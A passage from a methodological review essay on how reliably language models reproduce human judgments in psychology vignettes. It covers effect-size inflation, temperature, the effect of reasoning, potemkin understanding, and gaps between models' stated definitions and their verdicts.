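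Many models don't even reproduce the split in people's answers. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* repeated 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that had replicated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people. GPT-3.5 answered each about 1,000 times at the default temperature. In six of the studies, at least 99% of its answers to a central question were the same, so the planned analysis was impossible. The researchers call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded to matters of taste and morality as if they had one right answer.

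GPT-3.5 always preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to $50, while people were split almost evenly. It also always judged it impermissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, a view that 83% of people shared. Telling the model to answer as a person of random age, race, religion and education did not change its answer to the trolley question in any of 982 runs. But when the researchers reversed the order of the options, three of the nine uniform answers they checked changed substantially.

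### Effects that are too large

Uniform answers distort the size of an effect as well as the overall split. Psychologists often measure an effect by dividing the difference between the average answers in two conditions by the spread of answers within them:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

If a model's average ratings differ by as much as people's but its answers vary half as much, its $d$ is twice as large. A smaller spread also makes statistical significance easier to reach with the same number of answers.

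In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) measured this inflation on a large scale. They repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, using as many runs as the original study had participants. They counted a main effect (the average effect of one factor) as replicated if it was significant and in the same direction as in people.

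| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects replicated | 72.7% | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| Interactions replicated | 45.7% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Average size of main effects (people: 0.27) | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Significant main effects where people showed none | 67.8% | 79.5% | 82.8% |

The last row makes the first much less impressive. Based on the published totals, GPT-4 produced a significant result for about 85% of the main effects that were significant in people, but also for 68% of those that weren't. A significant effect in a model is therefore only weak evidence that people show the effect too. The direction of an effect is more informative. GPT-4 matched the human direction for 79.7% of main effects, where guessing would give 50%, but for only 61.8% of interactions. The deflation effect in causal judgment is part of an interaction, so a high replication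 rate for main effects isn't a reason to expect it in a model.

Cui and colleagues suggest that models may detect subtle effects that distraction and fatigue hide in human data. That could explain some of the extra significant results, but it doesn't fit how the effects grew. Less random noise would narrow the spread of answers but leave the average difference between conditions about the same. The spread did fall by about half, but the average difference also grew, by 147% in GPT-4, 234% in DeepSeek and 271% in Claude. It seems more likely that the models reacted too strongly to whatever the researchers had varied. Cui and colleagues also reworded the materials of about a third of the studies so that the models would notice the important details, although the other studies replicated about as often.

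GPT-4 replicated somewhat more effects from older studies than from newer ones (75.0% against 68.2%), and from freely available articles than from paywalled ones (73.5% against 65.1%). Memorisation would produce differences in this direction, but chance could also explain them. Claude replicated more effects from paywalled articles than from free ones.

### Can temperature restore the human spread?

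Raising the temperature is an obvious way to get more varied answers. Most earlier studies left it at the default or picked a value by hand, so readers couldn't tell how much of the uniformity came from the setting. Nunes and colleagues calibrated it for each model. They calculated the spread of people's ratings for each of the 16 published stories, tried ten temperatures with ten answers each, and kept the temperature whose spreads were closest to the human ones. The chosen temperatures were 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.0 for Llama 3.2 and 1.8 for GPT-4o.

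Even so, the models varied less than people. The average standard deviation was 1.16 points for people, about 0.7 for Gemini and Llama, and under 0.6 for Claude and GPT-4o. Some models gave certain stories the same rating every time.

A short calculation helps to explain why temperature can't solve the problem. If a model can only answer "yes" or "no", its probability of "yes" at temperature $T$ is

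$$p(T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

where $z$ measures how strongly it favours "yes". A model that answers "yes" 99% of the time at a temperature of 1 has a $z$ of about 4.6. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI's models accepted, it still answers "yes" 91% of the time. Getting down to 60% would take a temperature of about 11. But at that setting, every other story that the model had answered with 99% "yes" would also drop to 60%, including those on which nearly all people agree. Temperature also never moves a "yes" rate from above one half to below it, so it can't correct a model that disagrees with the majority.

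Wu and colleagues tested models released up to April 2026 and found that repeated answers still clustered tightly, so they asked each model to state how the answers would be distributed. This is closer to predicting people's verdicts than to giving its own. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of 25 questions about what is reasonable in law, likewise found that models tended to agree with people but gave more uniform answers than people did.

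Models' average answers are a safer basis for comparison with people than the spread of their answers, but even the averages predict people's answers less well than other people's answers do. In the text experiments of Wu and colleagues, the best model's averages accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93% for other people's answers. A check on 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants suggests that unreliable human data aren't the main reason for this gap. The new participants' averages accounted for 84% of the variation in the original averages, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

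### Does reasoning first change the verdict?

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and some services let the user choose how much. This could matter a lot for vignette studies, because a verdict that reverses after a little reasoning is poor evidence that the model applies a concept consistently.

Madur compared instant and reasoned answers from the same five models on 100 moral scenarios, with three answers per scenario in each mode. Reasoning changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The models also had to name the ethical theory behind each verdict, and the theory they named changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Some of these changes are probably noise, since a model's three verdicts in the same mode differed in up to seven scenarios.

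Claude used an average of 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning and Qwen3.5 used 2,639, so Claude's verdicts may have been stable only because it hardly reasoned. The scenarios also included many classics, such as the trolley problem. Madur notes that these were almost certainly discussed in the models' training data, which could also make their verdicts stable.

In instant mode, the models disagreed with one another on 21 scenarios, including pushing a man off a footbridge and torturing a suspect to find a bomb. On average, 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models agreed about each of these, rising to 6.7 when the models used reasoning. But Madur selected these scenarios because the instant answers had disagreed. If some of that disagreement was due to chance, a second round of instant answers would also have shown more agreement. It would also have produced a few new disagreements among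 the other 79 scenarios, and four did appear with reasoning. Comparing two rounds of instant answers would show how much change to expect without reasoning.

In their last experiment, Nunes and colleagues varied reasoning effort between low, medium and high in five models from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change in how they applied the rules. At low effort, GPT-OSS 120B was more likely to answer that someone had broken a rule. In Claude Sonnet 5, breaking the text of a rule raised the share of "yes" answers by 79 percentage points at low effort and by 69 at high effort. This effect had grown when people had to wait, so more reasoning in a model doesn't seem to work like more time for a person.

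A higher effort setting doesn't guarantee more reasoning. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 produced visible reasoning for only 3 of 24 answers at high effort. Nunes and colleagues take the mostly stable verdicts as a sign of fluency, since someone who has mastered a concept can usually apply it without working through steps. But a model that had memorised the answers wouldn't need to reason either, and this experiment used only the published stories.

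## Do a model's verdicts follow the definitions it states?

A model's verdicts can stay the same when a case is reworded or the model reasons for longer, yet still conflict with the definitions it gives. A model might call the chairman's harm to the environment intentional in every run, but in another conversation define an intentional result as one the agent aimed at. The chairman aimed only at profit, so the verdict conflicts with the definition. To measure how common such conflicts are, researchers have to collect definitions and verdicts from the same model and compare them case by case.

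### A procedure for finding a gap

The comparison has five steps:

1. Ask the model to define the word, in several fresh conversations that mention no cases. The request should be for exact conditions, because a definition that includes "usually" implies nothing about any particular case.
2. Give the definition and the vignettes to raters who don't know the model's verdicts. For each vignette, they mark whether the definition implies "yes", implies "no" or leaves the answer open.
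3. Collect the model's verdicts in other fresh conversations, asking each question several times.
4. Count the verdicts that conflict with the definition, and check which kinds of case they come from.
5. Put human participants through the same steps.

In an invented example, a model defines "intentional" as "aimed at by the agent". A researcher gives it 80 stories in which someone foresees a side effect without aiming at it. The side effect is harmful in 40 stories and helpful in the other 40. By the model's definition, none of the side effects is intentional, but the model calls 38 of the harmful ones and 2 of the helpful ones intentional, so half of its verdicts contradict its definition.

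Verdicts chosen by coin toss would also conflict with the definition about half the time, so the total alone is not very informative. But coin tosses would produce roughly 20 conflicts in each group, whereas 38 of the model's 40 conflicts involve harm. This suggests that the model applies a condition that its definition omits. The table compares the same 80 verdicts with two other definitions the model might have given.

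| Stated definition (invented) | Conflicts in harmful cases | Conflicts in helpful cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at by the agent | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Aimed at or foreseen by the agent | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Aimed at, or foreseen and harmful | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first two definitions produce the same total, although one is too narrow for the harmful cases and the other too broad for the helpful ones. The third fits nearly every verdict. A definition that mentioned blame instead of harm might fit just as well, since people usually blame agents for the harmful effects in such stories.

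A real model might define the concept as "aimed at" in seven conversations out of ten and "aimed at or knowingly brought about" in the other three, so the researcher would have to score the verdicts against each version. A vague definition, such as "an act that reflects the agent's will", would produce few conflicts because it settles few cases. The number of conflicts therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how many cases the definition settles. Verdicts that change from run to run will also sometimes conflict with any exact definition, even if the model has no systematic tendency to depart from it.

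Researchers have reason not to rely on a language model to judge what each definition implies about each story, even though ten definitions and 80 stories require 800 such judgments. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a study in which models judged definitions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. All the models missed the problem in 69 of them, and 62 of these had structural faults, such as a missing condition. In one case, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 accepted an incomplete definition while supplying the missing condition in its own reasoning. A model that does this would report what a better definition implies, which could hide the gap the researcher is looking for.

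Human raters may also fill in what they expect a definition of "intentional" to include. Replacing the word with an invented one makes this less likely. Raters would read that a result is "blick" if the agent aimed at it, and then decide whether each side effect is blick.

Human participants need extra precautions, because someone who has just written a definition may try to stick to it. Half of them could give their verdicts first, and the two tasks could take place on different days. The researcher should also compare each person's verdicts with that person's own definition. Suppose half of a group think a lie must be false, the other half don't, and everyone judges cases accordingly. Each person's verdicts then match their own definition, but whichever definition the researcher took as the group's would conflict with many of the group's verdicts.

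No published study appears to have done this whole comparison for knowledge, causation, intention or harm. Several have done parts of it, mostly with concepts whose definitions are less disputed.

### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use concepts they define correctly. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then failed to complete a poem in that scheme and, when asked, answered that its own words did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

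Their argument starts from how exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that marks every relevant example or definition as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the likely mistakes. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for instance, will reveal this when defining the word. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest sufficient set of questions a keystone set, $S$. If $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have, then

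$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A model may interpret a concept in a way that is not in $F_h$, so it could answer every question in $S$ correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere. Its scores on exams designed for people would then overstate what it understands.

In their main test, the researchers checked whether models could apply concepts they had defined correctly. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 notions from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, generate examples that met extra constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The table shows how often models failed these tasks for concepts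 they had defined correctly, and the figures for each domain are simple averages over the seven models.

| Task | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 27% | 21% | 35% | 28% |
| Generating | 40% | 71% | 16% | 40% |
| Editing | 34% | 42% | 29% | 40% |

The overall rate for editing is close to the game theory rate because that domain supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

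Mancoridis and colleagues report a classification rate of 0.55, although the models answered only about 28% of the questions incorrectly. They doubled the error rate for these yes-or-no questions so that 1 would mean chance performance, but left the rates for generating and editing as they were. Adjusting for guessing is reasonable, since a 28% error rate is more than half the 50% expected from random guessing. But they also describe their rate as the percentage of questions answered incorrectly, and a reader who takes 0.55 that way will think the models failed about twice as often as they did. Halving all three published rates would be wrong, because it would make errors in generating and editing look half as common as they were.

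Some of the failures may have little to do with the concept. One game theory task was to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs, with no number repeated, that had a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A model or a person could understand Pareto optimality and still fail to construct such a table. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory but misclassified only 18% of the examples.

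The labels for psychological biases are also open to dispute. The examples came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. For each example, three psychologists judged whether the writer showed a particular bias, such as assuming that other people have selfish motives, and the majority judgment counted as the correct answer. Models made the most classification errors in this domain, but a model that disagreed with two of the three psychologists may have applied the definition reasonably.

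### Would people pass the same test?

The most serious omission is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the 32 concepts. They define potemkins by contrast with human misunderstandings, and they say no person would give GPT-4o's combination of answers about the rhyme scheme. But students can memorise the definition of a Nash equilibrium and fail to find one in a table of payoffs. People may also, as Adha claims, define a lie as a false statement but give more weight to what the speaker believed when judging cases. If so, a correct definition is weak evidence that someone understands a concept, even when that someone is a person.

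The paper addresses two versions of this worry. One is that the tasks are too hard, and the paper responds with selected examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. GPT-4o's failed rhyme is a convincing example, but a few chosen cases don't show how often people would fail the other tasks.

The other reply concerns the choice of keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated stricter tests, in which a model had to define the concept and also classify several examples correctly. They then counted it as understanding the concept only if it answered ten further questions correctly. Adding more questions to the keystone improved the results only modestly. But the ten-question standard is demanding, since a model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would meet it only about 35% of the time. Even a much better keystone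 might therefore appear to help little.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, question the assumption that a model that can explain a concept should also be able to use it, and vice versa. In people, the two abilities go together reliably enough that success at one is good evidence of the other. A language model's output, they argue, comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, which can reinforce or override one another. On this view, GPT-4o may have had a sound procedure behind its explanation and still failed to rhyme because a worse procedure overrode it. The failure still shows that a correct definition is unreliable evidence of what the model will do next.

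### Do models accept their own examples?

Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that needs no expert labels. They asked each of nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether each one was an instance of the concept. A model's answers conflicted if, for example, it gave "stone" and "gone" as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and later answered that they were not one.

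The published scores are again doubled, so the rates given here are half the published ones. On average, models rejected their own labels 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before answering, did so in 2% or less. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with its own labels no more often than chance.

The researchers conclude that models hold conflicting notions of the same concept, which the results support for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but much less for the other models. DeepSeek-R1 never contradicted its own examples of psychological biases, yet 41% of its classifications in that domain differed from the psychologists'. It may have applied a consistent interpretation that differed from theirs, or it may have produced only obvious examples, which are easy to recognise later.

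A further test used questions from the MMLU benchmark. After answering a question correctly, a model wrote related questions, answered them, and produced altered answers with a subtle error. It then graded all these answers without being told which ones had been altered. Its grades differed from the expected grades 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues double this to 0.62 and describe the result as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, but the doubled figure can't be a lower bound on the share of wrong answers. Some of the mismatches could also have occurred because the model failed to insert an error when asked, and inserting errors is a different skill from understanding the concept.

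### Rules written as programs

All the models in that study date from early 2025 or before. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) ran a similar test on five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule for turning one grid into another. Each model wrote the rule as a computer program. In separate conversations, it judged whether new pairs of grids followed the rule, and it also produced pairs of its own.

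When a model writes its rule as a program, researchers can find out what the rule implies by running it on each pair. No rater has to interpret the wording, and nobody can fill in a missing condition. The programs agreed with the models' own classifications 86% of the time on the published puzzles and 61% of the time on 50 new puzzles made for the study.

Beger and colleagues report that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly. When the program was correct but the model's other answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on the published puzzles. But agreement was bound to be low in those cases, because a program that correctly marks a pair as invalid must disagree with a model that calls it valid.

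A more informative measure is how often a model contradicts a correct program it has written. The published counts imply that this happened in about 7% of classifications on the published puzzles, ranging from 3% for GPT-5.4 to 17% for MiniMax M2.5. On the new puzzles it happened in about 21%, but that estimate is rougher because the models wrote few correct programs for them. Newer models therefore do contradict their own programs, but much less often than the 21% agreement figure might suggest.

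The models were also too lenient towards near misses, much as the invented model called harm intentional too often. On the published puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 21% of the wrong answers that people had given when trying to solve them, but rejected only 2% of valid pairs. On the new puzzles, the five models accepted between 47% and 71% of people's wrong answers.

Not every conflict shows that a model failed to follow its own rule. Several rules can fit the few pairs shown, and a model may infer a different one in each conversation. Answers to repeated questions also vary. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five of their tasks. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given a single type of task five times. Most of the failures therefore didn't depend on comparing different uses of a rule.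 A study of definitions and verdicts would need the same check, with each kind of question repeated on its own.

Beger et al. tested their new puzzles on colleagues to check that people could solve them, but did not measure how often people contradict their own rules. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) shows how people's stated rules could be studied. It compared 2,456 rules stated by people with 914 stated by three models for the same kind of puzzle. People were much more likely to describe the grids in terms of objects. Their rules also used more terms specific to the intended concept in 13 of 16 groups of puzzles, though some of these differences were small.

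### Concepts without an agreed definition

The definition of a haiku and the correct program for a grid puzzle are settled, at least for scoring purposes, so if a model states the right rule and then breaks it, the mistake is in the verdict. With knowledge, the mistake may be in the definition. Suppose a model defines knowledge as justified true belief, then denies that Gettier's Smith knew that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. Its verdict contradicts its definition, but most philosophers would say the definition is wrong. This is still a gap between what the model states and how it judges cases, but it can't be scored as a failure to apply a correct rule.

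In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested models on 20 disputed concepts, including knowing, lying, consenting and being a friend. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One run of a model then proposed a case that the definition got wrong, another run revised the definition, and the process repeated for 10 or 50 rounds.

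In a good counterexample, the verdict on the case conflicts with the definition, so the game requires a model to work out what the definition implies and to judge the case. The models often failed at this. Five people with philosophical training, including both researchers, rated 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5 and accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60% of them. One rejected counterexample was meant to refute a definition requiring "close proximity" and described a family whose nearest neighbours lived two miles away. The raters pointed out that two miles can be close in the countryside, so the definition already covered the case.

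Repeatedly revising the definitions didn't improve them much. In the chains of 50 rounds, which mixed three models, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average. Opus's ratings of their accuracy levelled off after two rounds, and the share of counterexamples it accepted fell from 48% to 9%. Some conditions kept appearing and disappearing, such as the requirement that an expert understand principles, which did so about four times per chain. A researcher who wants a model's own definition should therefore probably ask for it directly, without a long series of challenges first.

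The human ratings also show that each definition needs several raters in the second step of the full comparison. Pairs of raters agreed on whether a counterexample was valid between 57% and 78% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.10 to 0.38. One definition of accusing was "to say someone did something wrong", and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted it, one thought the definition handled the case, and one found the definition ambiguous. Some of this disagreement was about the case itself, which raters in the full comparison would not have to judge, but they would face the same ambiguities in the wording of definitions.

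Drucker and Mahowald's study shows that models can produce some mismatches between definitions and cases when asked. It doesn't show how often models' own verdicts conflict with their own definitions, because it did not compare any model's own definition with verdicts collected separately. Asking a model for a counterexample also encourages it to find a conflict, whereas asking for an ordinary verdict doesn't.

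### When the rule is in the prompt

A researcher can also give the model a rule and ask for verdicts under it. In the invented example, the researcher would present the definition "aimed at by the agent" with each of the 80 stories and tell the model to use only that definition. If the model then answered "no" every time, it could evidently apply the definition, so its earlier verdicts must have depended on something else. If it still called most of the harm intentional, difficulty applying the rule might explain at least part of the gap.

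A model can still misuse the necessary information when it is given in the prompt. *KLEAR* (2026), a set of tests in Korean, varied how much each question required models to apply knowledge. When the prompt included the relevant knowledge, seven of eight models scored at least 83% on questions at the middle level. On the most demanding questions, the eight models scored between 63% and 94%. Adding statements that explained how to apply the knowledge raised these scores by 3 to 15 percentage points.

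Models are often used to judge the output of other AI systems, and studies of this practice provide more direct evidence about rules. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for conversations in which a helper supports someone in difficulty. One required the helper to ask about the person's situation before giving advice. They worded each criterion in four ways, in both Korean and English: as a plain requirement, a negated sentence with the same meaning, a requirement with a condition, and a requirement with an equivalent exception. Six inexpensive models judged 60 translated dialogues and 144 short constructed ones.

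With English rules, a model's verdict changed between the plain and negated versions in 12.1% of cases, and between the conditional and exception versions in 11.0%. With Korean rules, the figures were 14.1% and 14.9%. Translating a rule from one language to the other changed 10.8% of verdicts on plain requirements and about 15% on the rest. If two versions mean the same thing, at least one verdict in each conflicting pair is wrong, so a 14% rate of conflict means at least 7% of the verdicts were wrong.

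For example, a Korean criterion required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, which satisfied the criterion, but it reversed the criterion's meaning and answered that the counsellor had violated it.

Han and Kim used no human judges, so their results don't show whether people would do better with the same double negatives. Claude wrote the criteria and checked that the Korean and English versions matched. No person reviewed them before the experiment, so some pairs may differ slightly in meaning. Ordinary variation between runs probably explains some of the changes too, especially in GPT-5.4 nano, which was the least consistent when asked the same question again. In the constructed dialogues, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict between equivalent wordings in at most 3.5%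 of cases in either language. But it had reasoning switched on, and many of its answers were missing because they ran over the length limit.

Other rules in the same prompt can also change a verdict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) took 57 simplified rules from the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Six models judged whether 500 scenarios violated each rule, once with the rule on its own and once with all 57. The verdicts shifted by more than chance would explain for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model. Nearly all the shifts were towards leniency. In one scenario, an AI system told a user that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found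 no violation when it was given the full list.

Liao and colleagues also compared the verdict on the whole list with the separate verdicts. They scored "yes, violated" as 1, "unsure" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Breaking any rule breaks the list, so the verdict on the list $C$ for scenario $s$ should equal the highest separate score:

$$Y_C(s) = \max_{c_i \in C} Y_{c_i}(s)$$

The equation failed in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Longer lists would produce more failures even if a model read each rule equally well in both settings. For example, if a model judged the full list perfectly but wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate judgments, independently for each rule, the equation would fail in about 44% of harmless scenarios with 57 rules. The shift towards leniency on individual rules is therefore better evidence than the rise in failures that the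 surrounding rules affect a model's judgments.

It is less clear which verdicts are right. A model shown only the rule "be creative" may look too hard for a violation, and lawyers often interpret one provision in light of others. Nunes and colleagues found that models, like people, consider a rule's purpose as well as its text. But some of the affected rules were strict safety requirements, where unnoticed leniency could be dangerous. When the models had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, three became less inconsistent and two became more so.

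Definitions of knowledge and lying usually have several conditions, and some include a negation, such as the requirement that a belief not be true merely by luck. A researcher who gives a model such a definition should ask about each condition separately as well as about the whole definition. If the model answers that Smith's belief is true only by luck but also that he meets the definition, it has combined the conditions wrongly. If it answers that luck was not involved, it has misinterpreted the condition or the story.

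## Can the rule behind the verdicts be recovered, from outside or by asking the model?

A model whose verdicts conflict with its stated definition may still follow some other rule. The invented model in the previous section defined "intentional" as "aimed at", yet the definition "aimed at, or foreseen and harmful" fitted 76 of its 80 verdicts. A researcher can look for such a rule by finding one that predicts the verdicts, or by asking the model what its verdicts depend on.

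### Fitting a rule to verdicts

The outside route starts with verdicts on many vignettes whose factors the researcher knows. She chooses a general form for the rule, and a computer finds the numbers that make it fit best. A common form is the weighted sum. Each factor $F_i$ counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and the rule multiplies it by a number $w_i$, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of "yes":

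$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1F_1 + \dots + w_kF_k)}}$$

The AMCE gives the average effect of one factor, while a fitted rule combines all the factors into a prediction for each case.

How well a rule fits the verdicts depends on its form. In the invented results for the fuse story, the model answered "yes" with probability 0.9 when both heaters were needed and Ben's act was unusual, and 0.5 in the other three versions. A rule that simply adds an effect of unusualness to an effect of causal structure at best predicts 0.8 for the first version and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 for the others. Each prediction is off by 0.1 because the model's answer depends on the combination of the two factors. Including a separate term for the combination makes the fit perfect, but this doesn't show that the rule is right, since four adjustable numbers can match any four results.

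A rule should be judged by how well it predicts verdicts that were not used to fit it. It should do better than always guessing the model's most common answer, and better than rival rules of similar complexity. The model's consistency limits how accurate the rule can be. If a model gives its usual answer to each vignette 90% of the time, no rule can predict more than 90% of its individual answers. The new vignettes should differ from the old ones in more than names and places, and the rival rules should disagree about some of them.

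Even a rule that fits the model's verdicts may not be the one the model uses. A rule about blame may fit the verdicts on the side-effect stories as well as a rule about harm does, and more stories of the same kind won't distinguish the two rules. A story in which kidnappers force the chairman to start the programme might distinguish them, because he foresees the harm but hardly deserves blame for it.

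A rule that survived every such test could still only summarize some other process. For example, a model's verdict might depend on how closely a story resembles stories in its training text. If people's verdicts on those stories follow a rule, the model's verdicts will roughly follow it too, even though no step inside the model checks whether an effect was harmful. To find out whether the model uses the rule, researchers have to look inside it. They could change the activations that seem to represent harm and see whether the verdict changes as the rule predicts.

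### A causal theory of mops, pencils and whistles

A researcher can take a rule that psychologists have already tested on people instead of fitting a new one. Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, did this for the names of household objects. They used HIPE theory, which holds that people apply a word like "mop" using a small causal model. In this model, the reason someone made an object affects its physical structure, and a user's goal affects what he does with it. Structure and action together determine what happens. Once a story fully describes the structure and the action, the object's history and the user's goal should therefore make little further difference to whether people apply the word.

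Chaigneau and colleagues tested the theory on people in 2004. In their basic story, Jane ties thick cloth to a four-foot stick to wipe up a spill, and John later presses the cloth against another spill. Four further versions each spoil one factor:

- **History:** the object comes about by accident while Jane is clearing out the attic.
- **Structure:** plastic bags replace the cloth.
- **Goal:** John picks the object up absent-mindedly while looking for food.
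- **Action:** John holds it upside down and presses bare wood against the water.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate the name "mop" was, how well the story illustrated a mop's function, and how likely it was that John had wiped up the spill. Similar stories about a pencil and a whistle brought the total to 15 vignettes.

Musker and Pavlick gave these to GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) and the March 2023 version of GPT-4. On the 1 to 7 scale, GPT-4's results correlated with people's at 0.92 and GPT-3's at 0.67. With yes-or-no answers, the correlations were 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.81 for GPT-3.

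GPT-3's answers hardly followed the theory, despite its respectable 0.81. The theory predicts that spoiling the structure matters more than spoiling the history, and that spoiling the action matters more than spoiling the goal. Testing both predictions on each of the three questions gives six comparisons. GPT-3 got four right with yes-or-no answers and three on the rating scale, where guessing would get three. One of its mismatches with people was sensible, though. In the whistle story, a man whispers his dog's name into a shell instead of blowing into it, and the expected answer is that the dog won't come. GPT-3 answered that the dog probably would. When the researchers replaced the name with a random word, it answered that the dog would not.

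GPT-4 and people followed the theory on function and outcome. On naming, both departed from it by giving structure much more importance than anything else. Musker and Pavlick conclude that GPT-4 encodes the causal structure that HIPE describes. But a model that had only learned how people use the word "mop" would also match people's judgments, where the theory succeeds and where it fails.

Musker and Pavlick are reluctant to treat the match as evidence of human-like processing. Psychologists usually assume that a causal model of mops depends on experience of the physical world, which a language model trained on text presumably lacks. If the language model passes the test anyway, passing doesn't show that people rely on that experience either.

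### Fitting small causal networks

Dettki and colleagues fitted a rule to each model's answers in the study of causal probabilities described earlier. Their rule was a causal Bayes net, which combines a diagram of causes and effects with a formula for the probabilities. With two possible causes of an effect $E$, the formula is:

$$P(E) = 1 - (1-b)(1-m_1)^{C_1}(1-m_2)^{C_2}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths of the causes are $m_1$ and $m_2$, and $b$ is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect.

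Suppose that either Ana's or Ben's heater can blow the fuse, with $b$ at 0.1 and both strengths at 0.8. The formula then gives the fuse a 10% chance of blowing with both heaters off, 82% with one on and 96% with both on. We can also use these numbers to infer the cause from the effect. If each heater is on half the time, independently of the other, and the fuse has blown, there is an 89% chance that Ana's heater was on if Ben's was off. If Ben's was on, the chance is only 54%, because his heater is already a likely cause.

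Dettki and colleagues fitted the net to 10 of the 11 tasks and used it to predict the remaining one, leaving out each task in turn. The net described most models well and predicted several at least about as well as it predicted people. Asking the models to reason step by step improved the predictions and reduced the differences between models. The improvement was largest when the prompt contained irrelevant sentences.

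Judging by the fitted numbers, most models also allow less for unmentioned causes than people do. In Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average strength of the stated causes minus $b$ came close to its maximum of 1. When people knew that the effect had occurred, learning that one cause was present lowered their estimate for the other by only about 10 percentage points. The drop was typically much larger in the models. People also tended to change their estimate for one cause after learning about the other even when they knew nothing about the effect. The net rules this out, and most models didn't do it.

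It is less clear that the net reveals a rule behind the models' use of "cause". The prompts stated that each cause could bring about the effect on its own, which nearly states the rule. A good fit therefore shows that a model can apply a causal structure it has been given, but the model may use a different rule to decide whether Ben caused the fuse to blow. Predicting the eleventh task is also a fairly easy test, because all the tasks share one diagram.

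Step-by-step reasoning improves the fit, perhaps because it removes careless errors from a procedure the model was already using, or because it leads the model to write out a textbook calculation that it doesn't use when it answers immediately. In the second case, we would learn little from the better fit about the model's immediate verdicts.

### Asking a model for its decision weights

A researcher can also ask the model how much each feature counted towards its verdict and compare the answer with the factor weights she has measured. If GPT-4 reported that harm makes a large difference to whether it calls a side effect intentional, it would be right, since its measured weight for harm in the chairman cases was 1. But it could give the same answer without any information about itself, because many published papers describe this effect in people. A convincing test therefore needs weights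 that nobody could guess.

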